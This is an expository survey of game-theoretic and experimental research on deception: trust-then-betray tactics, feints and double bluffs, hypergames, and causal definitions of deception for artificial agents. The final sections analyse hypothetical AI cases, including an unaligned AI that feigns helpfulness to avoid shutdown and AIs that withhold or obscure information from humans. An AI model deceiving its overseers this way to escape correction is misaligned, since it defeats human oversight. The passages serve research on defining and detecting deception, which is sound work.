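A well-meaning adviser may also have a reason to lie. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes one whose honest advice would make her look biased. If she cares enough about her reputation, she lies about the facts to protect her listener's accurate belief about her type.

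### Knowing only the average

The rational receiver knows how likely an enemy is to lie in each period. In *Towards a theory of deception* (2005), a working paper that preceded their *A Theory of Deception* (2010), Ettinger and Jehiel assume that many targets know much less. They define deception as choosing actions to induce mistaken inferences and exploit them.

One of their illustrations is a Grimm fairy tale. A goat tells her kids that they can recognise the wolf by his rough voice and black feet. The wolf comes to the door twice and learns from the kids' refusals what they are checking. He softens his voice, whitens his feet with flour and gets in. A soft voice and white feet usually rule out a wolf, but they don't when the wolf knows the kids are checking for them.

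The theory groups the situations in which an opponent may act into *analogy classes*. The target knows the opponent's average behaviour in each class and assumes that the opponent behaves this way in every situation in the class. Jehiel, in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, gives a general formula for the average in a class α:

β(α) = Σ P(c) σ(c) / Σ P(c)

Here the sums run over the situations c in the class, σ(c) is the true probability of an action in situation c, and P(c) is the probability that play reaches c. Common situations therefore largely determine what the target expects in rare ones, including those where the stakes are high.

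In an *analogy-based expectation equilibrium*, each player chooses a best response to these averages, and the averages are correct for the strategies the players actually use. Players who also have to infer types use Bayes' rule with the averages in place of the true policies. Jehiel justifies this by imagining newcomers who receive only summary statistics about past play and adopt the simplest theory that fits those statistics.

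The deception works only if the target keeps separate averages for friends and enemies but lumps together the situations in which enemies act. A target that also lumped friends and enemies together would expect the same behaviour from both, so it could learn nothing about type from any action.

### Five reports from an informant

Suppose an informant makes five reports, and friends and enemies are equally common. Friends always tell the truth. Enemies tell the truth four times and lie in the fifth report, which matters most. The target correctly believes that enemies tell the truth 80% of the time, but applies this figure to every report. After four true reports, its probability for "enemy" is

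0.8⁴ × 0.5 / (0.8⁴ × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

The target thinks an enemy would lie in the next report with probability 0.2, so it expects a lie with probability 0.29 × 0.2, or about 0.06. A target who knew the enemy's policy would still put the probability of facing an enemy at 0.5, because both types make the same first four reports. It would expect a lie with probability 0.5. This fits the theorem that belief in the truth cannot weaken on average when the target knows the policies.

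Most of the coarse target's error is about what enemies do, rather than whether this informant is one. If we corrected only its belief about the type, it would still put the chance of a lie at only 10%. If we told it only that enemies always lie in the fifth report, it would put the chance at 29%.

The example also shows a limitation of Aitchison and colleagues' bonus, which depends only on the belief about type. The four true reports add a total of 0.54 to the enemy's bonus. A fifth would add another 0.16, but the lie subtracts 1.24 when the target discovers it. An enemy that cared only about the bonus would therefore never tell the lie that the true reports were meant to set up.

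The 80% figure stays correct only if enemies have a reason to keep following this policy. A coarse target expects the truth 80% of the time even from a known enemy, so an enemy who has been caught can still gain by lying. With the payoffs from the 20-period game, an enemy does better by waiting until the fifth report to lie than by lying in every report only if the fifth report counts about 11 times as much as each of the others.

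Ettinger and Jehiel relate the target's mistake to the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to underestimate how much a person's situation affects their behaviour. They cite a 1977 study by Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz in which some participants asked others difficult questions drawn from their own esoteric knowledge. The answerers thought they were less knowledgeable than the questioners, even though the questioners had chosen questions they could answer themselves. The coarse target similarly takes four true reports as evidence of good character, even though an enemy in that situation would have made them too.

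Jehiel allows for several explanations of the analogy classes. The target may have seen only aggregate statistics, may overlook differences that are not salient, or may group situations to make learning easier. Better data would fix the problem of aggregate statistics but might not help a target that overlooks differences.

### Looking a buyer in the eye

Ettinger and Jehiel apply the theory to a monitoring game and two simple bargaining games. Their introductory example is about eye contact, and it works well as a negotiation. Suppose half of all people are manipulative and slightly dislike making eye contact, while the other half slightly enjoy it. One encounter in ten is a negotiation, in which a buyer signs only if she is at least 80% sure the seller is not manipulative. Nothing is at stake in the other nine, so only the non-manipulative people make eye contact in those.

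In negotiations, everyone makes eye contact. Manipulative people therefore do so in 10% of their encounters overall. A buyer who knows only this average gives a seller who looks her in the eye a probability of

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.91

of being non-manipulative, and she signs. The correct probability is 0.5, because eye contact reveals nothing in a negotiation. The buyer knows perfectly well that she is negotiating but does not use this fact when she interprets the seller's behaviour.

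The trick no longer works every time if more than a quarter of encounters are negotiations, because manipulative people's overall rate of eye contact would then exceed 25% and the buyer's probability would fall below 80%. A rational buyer applies the same 25% limit to negotiations alone, so manipulative sellers can look sincere to her in only a quarter of them. In equilibrium she declines often enough that they gain nothing from it. With the coarse buyer, they can gain by making eye contact only in negotiations.

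### How people played the informant game

Ettinger and Jehiel tested the theory with 417 participants, mostly students, in Paris between 2007 and 2019. In a standard session, ten people were receivers, eight played enemies and two machines played friends. They played the 20-period game five times with random matching. Each human sender had to lie 9, 10 or 11 times in a game but could choose when. Receivers knew that one sender in five was a truthful machine and that human senders lied half the time on average, but nobody told them what the senders earned.

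A coarse receiver applies the 50% figure to every period. As true reports accumulate, the probability he assigns to the sender being an enemy falls from 80% in period 1 to 20% in period 5. He therefore assigns a probability of only 10% to a lie in the key period, compared with 35% for the rational receiver in equilibrium.

Ettinger and Jehiel compare the results with an analogy-based equilibrium in which a quarter of senders and receivers are rational and the rest are coarse. Coarse senders do not see that a report affects later trust, so they lie at random, and one in 32 of them follows the deceptive tactic by chance. Rational senders always use the tactic, so the predicted share of all senders who follow it is 27%.

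In the standard sessions, human senders used the tactic 28% of the time, twice the 14% that the fully rational equilibrium predicts. Senders who used it averaged 361 points in the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier (the experiment multiplied payoffs by 100). In the rational equilibrium, the two averages would be equal.

In 212 of the 500 games, the receiver reached the key period without having seen a lie. The sender was a machine in 100 of these games, and nearly all the human senders in the other 112 lied in that period, so the chance of a lie was slightly over one half. On average, the receivers acted as if it were about 29%.

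Of these receivers, 57% trusted the sender more and more up to and including the key period, as expected of coarse receivers. Another 24% became more cautious in the key period, and the rest fitted neither pattern. The trusting group had an expected gain of 615 points over the first five periods, against 695 for the cautious group. The trusting receivers would have done better by ignoring every report and always choosing 0.5, which guaranteed 675 points.

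The estimate that three quarters of people reason coarsely is based on the senders' behavior. Ettinger and Jehiel chose the share of rational players that reproduces the 28%, then checked whether it also fit the receivers. The 24% of receivers who became cautious match that share well. The 57% who were trusting fall short of three quarters, though receivers' mistakes in applying Bayes' rule could explain some of the difference.

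In extra sessions reported in the 2016 paper, Ettinger and Jehiel asked receivers how likely they thought they were to be facing a machine. The trusting receivers treated a true report in period 5 as no more informative than one in period 4. The cautious receivers became much more confident after a true report in period 5, as they should if they expected any remaining enemy to lie then. This is useful evidence because higher stakes alone could have made people cautious in the key period, but would not explain why they learned more from a true report in it.

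Changing the game produced mixed results for both theories:

| Version | Senders who used the tactic | Rational prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 14% |
| One sender in ten is a machine | 25% | 7.5% |
| Key period counts ten times as much | 19% | 18% |
| Receivers know the senders' payoffs | 19% | 14% |
| Game ends after the key period | 5% | 14% |

With coarse players, the predicted rate is about 27% in every row. When the key period counted ten times as much, the observed rate almost exactly matched the rational equilibrium prediction. But telling the truth until the key period and then lying still earned 675 points, compared with 403 for lying earlier, which should not happen if receivers are rational.

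Neither theory explains the last row, where the game ended after the key period and the tactic's frequency dropped to near the 3% that random lying would produce. Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge this and suggest that people may have reasoned differently because the game was simpler.

Experience made receivers harder to fool. In the last two rounds of the standard sessions, 30% of those who had previously met a sender using the tactic became cautious in the key period, compared with 3% of those who had not. Receivers who knew the senders' payoffs learned faster, and by the third round the tactic no longer earned more than lying before the key period. The theory therefore describes newcomers best. Ettinger and Jehiel argue that such deception still matters in practice because new people keep replacing experienced ones.

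Level-k reasoning can also produce the tactic. If the simplest senders lie at random and the simplest receivers believe everything, a level-1 sender waits until period 5 to lie, and a level-1 receiver behaves like a coarse receiver. But a level-2 receiver would believe the first four reports completely and then expect a lie with probability 0.8. A level-3 sender would anticipate this and tell the truth in the key period. The 2016 paper reports almost no level-3 senders and no sign of level-2 receivers.

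### Opponents who count past actions

A target may expect the future to resemble the past without thinking about types. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents whose next move depends only on how often the deceiver has played each action. One such opponent always picks the action that would have earned the most against all the deceiver's past actions. The paper gives a pool hustler as an example of someone who exploits this.

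They measure the gain from deception against the most a player could earn by announcing a fixed set of probabilities and sticking to them. Bluffing at a known rate is therefore not deceptive in their sense, but each bluff in the poker game is deceptive by Sobel's later definition.

The gain can be large. In one of their games, both players choose heads or tails. The opponent wins a point from the deceiver if the choices match and loses one if they differ, but it can also sit out for a tiny certain gain. A deceiver that announces even odds averages zero. If it alternates between heads and tails instead, one choice has been played more often after every odd round, and the opponent bets on that choice just as the deceiver switches to the other. When the counts are level, the opponent sits out. The deceiver wins about 50 points in 100 rounds, even though the pattern is obvious from the order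 of its moves.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the gain from deception can be arbitrarily large in some games and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even when payoffs are bounded. The gain is zero in games where one action is always best for the opponent, because the opponent would choose that action whatever it expected. In simulations with random payoffs, the gain was much larger in zero-sum games than in games where both players could benefit.

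An opponent can be hard to exploit fully even when the deceiver knows exactly how it learns. If the opponent always picks the best action against the deceiver's entire past play, finding a sequence of moves that guarantees any fixed fraction of the maximum payoff is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. No efficient method exists unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. A deceiver with only a few actions can still compute the best sequence exactly, because the opponent's choice depends only on how many times each action has been played, and there are relatively few combinations of these counts.

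The problem is easier if the opponent remembers only the last *m* rounds. The deceiver can then divide the game into blocks of *m* rounds, using one block to fill the opponent's memory and the next to profit from it. If payoffs are never negative, either the odd or the even blocks contain at least half of the maximum total payoff, so a deceiver who profits in the better set earns at least half of what perfect planning would achieve. The hustler does much the same when he loses a few low-stakes games before the high-stakes one.

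An opponent that only counts reports can be deceived this way repeatedly. After one lie, Ettinger and Jehiel's coarse receiver knows that the sender is an enemy, because friends never lie. A count-based opponent would instead see four truths and one lie from the informant, and might well believe the sixth report.

### What the deceiver has to know

The enemy with five reports needs to predict that the target will take four truths as a sign of friendship and will not treat the fifth report differently. This prediction is a second-order belief if the enemy represents what the target will conclude. The target needs only a belief about the informant's type and a figure for how often enemies lie. It need not consider what the informant thinks of the target.

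Against a count-based opponent, the deceiver does not need the second-order belief. Ahmadi and colleagues describe the opponent as believing that past frequencies predict the next move, but their algorithms use only a rule that converts counts into actions. One algorithm works without being given the opponent's rule. It starts with a list of candidate rules with limited memory, tries a sequence of actions designed for each, and increasingly repeats whichever sequence gives the highest payoff. This guarantees at least half of the maximum payoff, minus a loss that becomes negligible in a long game, provided the deceiver has an action that always gives both players zero and can repeat it to clear the opponent's memory.

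People may learn the tactic in the same way. Ettinger and Jehiel retell a story about a waiter called Vincent, who would win a large party's trust by steering the first customer towards a cheaper starter, then recommend the most expensive wine. Vincent may have worked out what the customers would conclude about him, or he may have noticed that his tips were higher on evenings when he did this. The senders in the experiment could likewise have reasoned about the receivers' beliefs or followed a familiar rule about winning trust before abusing it, and one cannot tell which they did from how often they used the tactic.

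The rational receiver's deception is the most demanding in the theory, because he has to predict what the sender will conclude about how he reasons. In the equilibrium with coarse players, he knows that rational senders never lie early, so the true chance of a lie in period 1 is 30%. But he acts as if it were 40%, as a coarse receiver would, because otherwise a rational sender might realise that he is on guard. He keeps this up for four periods and becomes suspicious in the fifth.

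## Feints and double bluffs: when a lie or a truth misleads

An informant who might be a friend can build up trust and then exploit it with one lie. Generals also mislead each other, even though a known enemy has no trust to exploit and his target seems to have reason to ignore whatever he says. They do it with signals that take almost no effort or resources to send, and some of those signals are true.

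Crawford compares two war stories. In 1944 the Allies could invade France at Calais or in Normandy. They set up a fake army in the Thames estuary to suggest they would land at Calais. The Germans concentrated their defences at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. In *Three Kingdoms*, a Chinese novel by Luo Guanzhong, General Cao Cao is fleeing after a defeat and has to choose between an easy main road and the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming lies in wait on Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao thinks the fires are a trick to scare him off an unguarded road, so he takes that road and walks into the ambush.

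The Allies misled the Germans by getting them to believe a false signal. Kongming's signal was true, but it misled Cao Cao because he thought Kongming expected him to believe it.

Crawford asks why anyone responds to a signal that an enemy can fake so easily. He also asks why both winners settled for the smaller prize. An undefended Calais was worth more to the Allies than an undefended Normandy, and Kongming would rather have fought on the main road. If they expected the trick to work, they could have reversed it and won more. (Crawford admits that the real history of D-Day was much more complex.)

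### Why an enemy's message should carry no information

Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, an early version of an article he published in 2003, reduces D-Day to four outcomes. The numbers are what the Allies gain and the Germans lose:

| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | *a* | 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

Here *a* is greater than 1 (Crawford's example is 1.4). Before the attack, the Allies send the message "Calais" or "Normandy". The message has no direct effect on payoffs, and the Allies can still attack either place.

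Without messages, in equilibrium, the Allies attack Calais with probability 1/(1 + *a*), or 42%, and the Germans defend Normandy with the same probability. The Allies gain *a*/(1 + *a*) on average, or 0.58.

Now suppose the messages reveal something. The Allies name each place half the time, and they attack Calais 62% of the time after saying "Calais" and 22% after saying "Normandy". Germans who know this will defend whichever place the Allies name. The Allies then gain 0.38 after "Calais" and 0.31 after "Normandy", far less than 0.58. In a game of pure conflict, anything the target learns helps the target and so hurts the sender. The sender therefore does better with a message that reveals nothing. The target has no reason to listen to such a message, so nobody is deceived in this equilibrium, even by Sobel's standard.

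The economists Hendricks and McAfee had earlier modelled the feint as a real allocation of troops that the defender sees imperfectly. In their equilibrium, some feints succeed. Crawford objects that a fake army costs much less than real troops. Their model also treats the two landing sites alike, so it cannot explain why the Allies feinted at Calais and not at Normandy.

### Who lies, who believes and who inverts

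Crawford's own explanation starts from level-k reasoning. He suggests that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, first work out its literal meaning and only then think about motives. The lowest level is therefore a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes it. Every higher level responds best to the level just below it in the other role:

| Level | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
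| 0 | Tells the truth | Believes |
| 1 | Lies, expecting belief | Believes, expecting the truth |
| 2 | Lies, expecting belief | Inverts, expecting a lie (**Cao Cao**) |
| 3 | Tells the truth, expecting inversion (**Kongming**) | Inverts, expecting a lie |
| 4 | Tells the truth, expecting inversion | Believes, expecting the truth |

After that, the pattern repeats every four levels, so a receiver who believes a message may be either very naive or very suspicious. Crawford allows that the Germans may have inverted the message one time too many.

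If we count beliefs as in the pool hall, Cao Cao's suspicion is third-order and Kongming's anticipation of it is fourth-order. But Luo has both generals quote maxims. Cao Cao cites the advice in military texts to show force where one is weak, and Kongming cites a tactic of "letting weak points look weak and strong points look strong". Like the stranger who has heard of hustlers, a general who follows such a maxim needs only a first-order belief. Kongming may simply have known that Cao Cao followed the military texts.

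Level 3 explains Kongming's truthful message but not his choice of road. A level-3 sender is sure that the receiver will invert the message, so he would light his fires on the main road and wait there. Likewise, a level-1 Allied commander would feint at Normandy and land at Calais. In Crawford's model, all these simple senders try for the larger payoff and differ only in the message they send.

### Adding sophisticated players

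Crawford therefore adds sophisticated players, who know how common each kind of player is and respond optimally to the whole mixture, including other sophisticated players. Nobody can see what kind of player the opponent is.

Suppose that 60% of senders are simple liars, 20% are simple truth-tellers and 20% are sophisticated. Among receivers, 50% believe messages, 20% invert them and 30% are sophisticated. Suppose also that sophisticated Allies say "Calais" and attack Normandy.

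A sophisticated German who hears "Normandy" knows he faces a simple liar, because only simple liars say it, and he defends Calais. If he hears "Calais", the sender is equally likely to be a truth-teller, who will attack Calais, or a sophisticated player, who will attack Normandy. His expected loss is then 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if he defends Calais and 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 if he defends Normandy, so he defends Calais after either message.

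A sophisticated Allied commander can foresee this and compare his options:

| Message | Attack | Receivers who defend the wrong place | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Calais" | Normandy | Believers and sophisticated | 0.80 |
| "Normandy" | Calais | Believers | 0.70 |
| "Normandy" | Normandy | Inverters and sophisticated | 0.50 |
| "Calais" | Calais | Inverters | 0.28 |

The best choice is to feint at Calais and attack Normandy, the smaller prize, because every sophisticated German is defending Calais against the simple senders. If inverters outnumber believers, the best message can be true. The sender then says "Normandy" and attacks Normandy, just as Kongming chose to tell the truth.

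When believers outnumber inverters, the D-Day equilibrium requires

*a* × (share of believers) + (share of inverters) < 1

and the share of sophisticated senders must be less than *a* times the share of truth-tellers. If there are three believers for every inverter and three liars for every truth-teller, believers must make up less than 58% of receivers and sophisticated players less than 26% of senders.

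If more receivers believe the message, attacking Calais, the larger prize, becomes worth the risk. When 60% believe it, 20% invert it and 20% are sophisticated, feinting at Normandy and attacking Calais earns 0.84, against 0.80 for the opposite plan. A later survey, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, rules out any such equilibrium in pure strategies, but the conditions in Crawford's 2001 version allow one, and these payoffs support those conditions. The model therefore explains the choice of Normandy only if not too many receivers believe the message. Crawford considers that plausible, but nobody can measure the shares for the generals of 1944.

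In this model, a message about intentions is also evidence about how the sender reasons. Hearing "Calais" raises the sophisticated German's probability that he faces a sophisticated sender from 20% to 50%. If the sender is sophisticated, the German still defends Calais and loses, but his beliefs have moved towards the truth. The other message would have wrongly convinced him that he faced a simple liar. By Sobel's definition the feint does not deceive him, and Aitchison and colleagues' bonus would penalise it by 0.92. Crawford also says that a sophisticated sender cannot truly fool a sophisticated receiver in equilibrium. The German accepts an occasional loss in order to exploit the mistakes of simple senders.

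If sophisticated players are common in both roles, they randomise in a way that cancels any gain from fooling the simple ones. Everyone then does as well on average as in the game without messages. Otherwise, sophisticated players earn more than simple ones, so their numbers might grow over time. The growth would stop once the two groups earned the same, leaving some simple players in the population.

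### Exaggeration in the laboratory

The same reasoning applies to messages about what a sender wants or knows. Four days before the 2004 US presidential election, Osama bin Laden released a broadcast attacking George W. Bush. According to the writer Ron Suskind, CIA analysts concluded that bin Laden wanted to help Bush win. *Structural Models* treats this as a game in which the voter wants whichever candidate bin Laden opposes. A voter at level 0 or 1 takes the attack at face value and votes for Bush, while a level-2 voter suspects reverse psychology and votes for his opponent, John Kerry.

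In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) tested how people send and read such messages. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a number *S* from 1 to 5 and sent the receiver a number from the same range. The receiver then chose a number *A* and earned 110 − 20|*S* − *A*|^1.4 points, so matching *S* was best. The sender earned 110 − 20|*S* + *b* − *A*|^1.4, so he wanted the receiver to choose *S* + *b*, where the bias *b* was 0, 1 or 2. Both players knew how the game worked.

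With no bias, the most informative equilibrium is for senders to tell the truth. With a bias of 1, they reveal only whether the number is 1 or something higher. With a bias of 2, messages carry no information and the receiver always chooses 3. A 2009 version by Wang and colleagues gives these results from sessions in which players kept changing partners:

| Bias | Correlation of *S* and *A*: equilibrium | Observed | Receiver's average points: equilibrium | Observed |
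|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 110.0 | 101.3 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 91.4 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 80.8 | 80.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that people communicate more than equilibrium theory allows. In this table, that is true only when the bias is 2. Even then, the receivers earned no more from the extra information than they would have by ignoring every message, because they did not discount the exaggeration enough.

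In the level-k explanation, a level-1 sender adds the bias once, expecting to be believed, and a level-2 sender adds it twice, expecting the receiver to subtract it once. With a bias of 1, a sender who sees a 2 says "2" at level 0, "3" at level 1 and "4" at level 2. Wang and colleagues count each round of suspicion as one level, while the table of generals counts it as two, so Kongming would be at level 2 by their count. They classified 17 senders by their messages: one at level 0, four at level 1, three at level 2, four as sophisticated and four as following the equilibrium. The remaining sender fitted no type.

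Messages alone are indirect evidence of reasoning, so Wang and colleagues also tracked the eyes of ten of these senders. A level-1 sender should look at the payoffs for the actions *S* and *S* + *b*, and a level-2 sender should also look at *S* + 2*b*. They scored how well each person's gaze fitted each pattern, where zero means random scanning. The four level-1 senders averaged 0.27 for their own pattern and 0.23 for the level-2 pattern. The two level-2 senders averaged 0.25 and 0.24, which hardly distinguishes the levels.

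Senders also looked about five times as long at the payoffs for the true number as at those for any other number. Wang and colleagues see this as a failure to take the point of view of the receiver, who does not know the true number. But a level-1 sender doesn't need to do that if he assumes the receiver will choose whatever number he names. He only has to find the action he likes best in the row for the true number.

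### Telling the truth in order to be disbelieved

Suspicion leads to bigger exaggerations when the sender has five numbers to choose from, but when only two messages are possible, it can lead the sender back to the truth, as it did Kongming. Sutter (2009), in *Deception Through Telling the Truth?!*, argues that a true message is deceptive if the sender expects the receiver not to follow it and sends it for that reason. Sobel's definition can also cover such cases because it separates lying from deceiving.

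Sutter paired 570 people in Germany. Each sender knew what two options would pay both players and told the receiver which one would earn the receiver more. The receiver knew only the message, and chose an option. One option always paid the receiver more and the other always paid the sender more. Before learning the choice, senders said which option they expected the receiver to pick. The 2007 version by Sutter reports these shares of senders:

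| What the sender did | Sender can gain €1, receiver lose €1 | Sender can gain €1, receiver lose €10 | Sender can gain €10, receiver lose €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied, expecting belief | 41% | 33% | 56% |
| Told the truth, expecting disbelief | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| Told the truth, expecting belief | 31% | 36% | 9% |
| Lied, expecting disbelief | 2% | 2% | 3% |

If deception means lying, 59% of senders deceived when they had €10 to gain. The figure rises to 89% if we count everyone who expected the receiver to pick the sender's preferred option.

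Most of these double bluffs failed, because 72% of receivers did what the message suggested. With €10 at stake, the figure was 74%. At that rate, if receivers followed true and false messages equally often, a true message earned the sender €7.60 on average and a lie earned €12.40. Sutter acknowledges that he is measuring the intention to deceive. A receiver who trusted a true message was not deceived under a definition based on the target's actual beliefs, even if the sender meant to deceive them.

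The expectations alone do not prove that intention either, because some senders may have told the truth on principle while doubting that anyone would believe them. To check this, Sutter ran the game with 68 pairs of teams of two or three people and filmed the senders' discussions. About a quarter of the sending teams lied. Of the 52 that told the truth, 37 expected the receivers to choose the wrong option. In 34 of those teams, members said that the truth would earn them more because the receivers would take it to mean the opposite. The other three teams wanted to avoid lying.

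This is unusually direct evidence that people reason about what others will believe. It is weaker for individuals, because nobody recorded their reasons and they may have reasoned less strategically than the teams. Some teams noticed that the receivers might foresee the double bluff, in which case a lie would work better, and that the receivers might foresee that too. All the teams that discussed this regress told the truth.

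### Players who see different games

Players at different levels disagree about how the other side reasons, but they agree about what game they are playing. In a *hypergame*, they may disagree about the game too. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hypergame as a set of players, each with a "perceptual game", which is the player's own picture of who is taking part, what each participant can do and which outcomes each prefers.

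At level 0, all players have the same view of the game. At level 1, their views differ but nobody realises it. At level 2, at least one player knows that the views differ and has a belief about another player's view, which is a second-order belief. At level 3, a player has a belief about what a second player thinks a third player's view is. The survey stops at level 3 because people seldom reason more deeply.

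In one example, a player of rock-paper-scissors does not know that scissors is allowed. This player should always choose paper, which beats rock and ties with paper. An opponent who is unaware of the player's ignorance will still sometimes play scissors and win with a move the player thought impossible, which hypergame theorists call *strategic surprise*. An opponent who knows of it can play scissors every time. The deceiver's type includes an action that the target has never considered. Harsanyi's types can also represent hidden actions, but Bayes' rule can lead the target to suspect one only if the target already gave it some probability.

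A target who has a picture of the deceiver's picture must also decide how far to rely on it. One version of the theory, by Vane, adds a number *g* for the "fear of being outguessed" and values a plan at

(1 − *g*) × (expected payoff if the player's beliefs are right) + *g* × (worst expected payoff)

Suppose a German commander is 80% sure that the Allies will attack Calais. If he is right about the odds, he loses 0.2 on average by defending Calais, but he loses 1 in the worst case. If he randomises as in the equilibrium without messages, his average loss is 0.58 whatever the Allies do. Defending Calais is the better plan as long as *g* is below about 0.48.

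Trencsenyi and colleagues found 49 works that use hypergames to guide an agent's own decisions, most often in cybersecurity, where defenders set up decoys for attackers. Nearly half are purely theoretical, and nine of the 15 most practical ones use simplified versions of hypergames. They include Aitchison and colleagues' hidden-role model as a second-order hypergame, but class it as only conceptually based on the theory. The basic definition of a hypergame describes who has a false picture but not how an action changes it, which the hidden-role model calculates with Bayes' rule.

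## A weak defender who acts strong: definitions built for artificial agents

In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) use a small game between a defender and an attacker to define deception for artificial agents. The defender knows whether its force is strong or weak. The attacker doesn't, but can see whether the defender holds its ground or retreats.

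Nine defenders in ten are strong. A defender of either type gains 2 if the attacker stays away. A strong defender also gains 1 for defending, and a weak one gains 1 for retreating. The attacker gains 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise.

In one equilibrium, every defender defends and the attacker attacks only those that retreat. A weak defender earns 2 by defending; if it retreated, it would be attacked and earn only 1. The attacker learns nothing from seeing a defence, so it still thinks the defender is 90% likely to be strong and stays away, which is a mistake in the 10% of cases where the defender is weak.

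The earlier definitions disagree about this case. Aitchison and colleagues' bonus is zero, because the attacker's belief doesn't change. Kartik and colleagues would see no deception, since 90% is the right figure for defenders in general. Sobel would call the weak defender's action deceptive, because retreating, which the attacker takes as a sign of weakness, would have brought the attacker's belief closer to the truth.

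Ward and colleagues wanted a definition that also works for programs that learn from rewards. People disagree about whether such a program has beliefs or intentions, and it may act without consulting any model of the target, as the red soldier does. The definition therefore relies only on what agents do and what they would have done in other circumstances.

### A diagram for asking "what if"

A *structural causal game* is a diagram together with probabilities for its chance events. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for payoffs, and circles for facts settled by chance, such as the defender's strength. A solid arrow means that one thing affects another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent can see when it decides. In the war game, one dotted arrow runs from the defender's strength to the defender's decision, and another from that decision to the attacker's. The agents' policies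 determine the probabilities of their decisions.

We add a dotted arrow from the defender's strength to the attacker's decision and recompute the attacker's best policy to find out what the attacker would do if it knew that strength. We can also replace the defender's policy to find out what would have happened if the defender had behaved differently.

### Deception without beliefs or intentions

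*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives an earlier definition that mentions neither beliefs nor intentions. Its main example is an AI that is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not. The AI chooses whether to help humans, and a human who sees this choice decides whether to shut it down. The AI gains 1 for acting according to its type and loses 1 otherwise. It also gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down.

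If each type acted naturally, the human would shut down every AI that didn't help. An unaligned AI would then end up with 1 − 10 = −9. By helping, it gets −1 + 10 = 9, so in equilibrium both types help and the human shuts down neither. Under the 2022 definition, an AI has an incentive to deceive the human about its type if:

- the human would have decided differently under some other, less profitable policy of the AI's;
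- the AI's policy would make no difference to the decision if the human could see its type;
- the human decides differently from how they would if they could see its type.

All three hold here. A human who could see the type would shut down the unaligned AIs, whatever they did.

Ward and colleagues prove that truthfulness is best for the target when the deceiver affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision. They call a policy truthful if it leads the target to act as though it had seen the hidden fact. The theorem assumes that knowing the fact does not itself make the target suffer, so Sobel's dying patient, who suffers from the knowledge itself, is not a counterexample.

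The definition is broad. In one example, adapted from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, an AI reports whether a diamond is still in a vault. It is rewarded for giving precise coordinates that no human can understand, when it could have said "it's there" or "it's gone", so the human does not know whether the diamond is there. The AI has an incentive to deceive under this definition, even though its reward does not depend on what the human concludes.

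In another example, an AI in a nuclear command system can pass on or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. The AI's goal is to prevent a launch, and the human wants to launch only if an attack is coming. When an attack is more likely than not, the human would launch without the report, so the AI passes it on. When an attack is less likely, the AI withholds the report. Withholding it counts as deception even though the AI does not know what the report contains.

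Ward and colleagues think this definition is broad enough that a guarantee that a system never deceives in this sense would be very reassuring. But they also see its breadth as a weakness, because it does not distinguish planned deception from deception that is a side effect. They propose adding intention to the definition and distinguishing an honest agent, which accurately reports what it believes, from a truthful one, which accurately reports the facts.

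### Reading belief and intention from behaviour

In their 2023 definition, Ward and colleagues adopt the philosopher Thomas Carson's view that to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. They then give a behavioural test for each mental term in that definition.

An agent *believes* a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would act differently if it knew the statement was false. In equilibrium the attacker never attacks, which is also what it would do if it knew the defender was strong. If it knew the defender was weak, it would attack. It therefore believes the defender is strong, and this belief is false when the defender is weak.

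Philosophers call this *acceptance*, and it is coarser than probability. The attacker would behave the same way if it thought "strong" was only 51% likely, so the test would assign it the same belief. In the earlier bluffing game, the target gives "weak" a probability of 0.25 after every bet, but calls two times in three. By this test, he believes the card is strong when he folds and weak when he calls. A bluff would then deceive him only when he folds, which is also the only time it wins the bettor money. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise, and that behaviour may not always reveal what an agent believes or intends.

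An agent *intends* to influence something if that influence is the reason for its choice. To test this, we suppose the effect was already guaranteed and check whether the agent would have chosen differently. If the attacker were certain not to attack, a weak defender could retreat and earn 3. It settles for 2 only because the attacker might otherwise attack, so it intends to influence the attacker's decision.

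A deceiver then deceives a target about a statement if:

1. the deceiver intends to bring about the target's decision;
2. the target believes the statement, and it is false;
3. the deceiver does not believe the statement.

The weak defender meets the third condition because it would defend whether it was strong or weak, so its behaviour does not depend on the statement "I am strong". The defender can see that it is weak, but the test does not use this directly.

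### Accidents and side effects

Ward and colleagues use two accidents to show what the new conditions exclude. In the first, a submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield to another submarine, but noise garbles the message and the receiver gets the location wrong. The sender wanted to influence where the other submarine went, but it was aiming for the best outcome and did not intend the mistake. In the second, a tennis umpire who sees correctly 99% of the time calls a ball in when it was out. He wanted the player to believe the call, but he believed it himself.

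Applying both definitions to all the cases gives:

| Case | Deceptive in 2022? | Deceptive in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak defender defends | Yes | Yes |
| AI gives unreadable coordinates | Yes | No, it doesn't care what the human guesses |
| Noise garbles an honest signal | Yes | No, the sender didn't intend the error |
| Umpire makes an honest mistake | Yes | No, he believes the call |
| AI withholds a report it hasn't read | Yes | Unclear |

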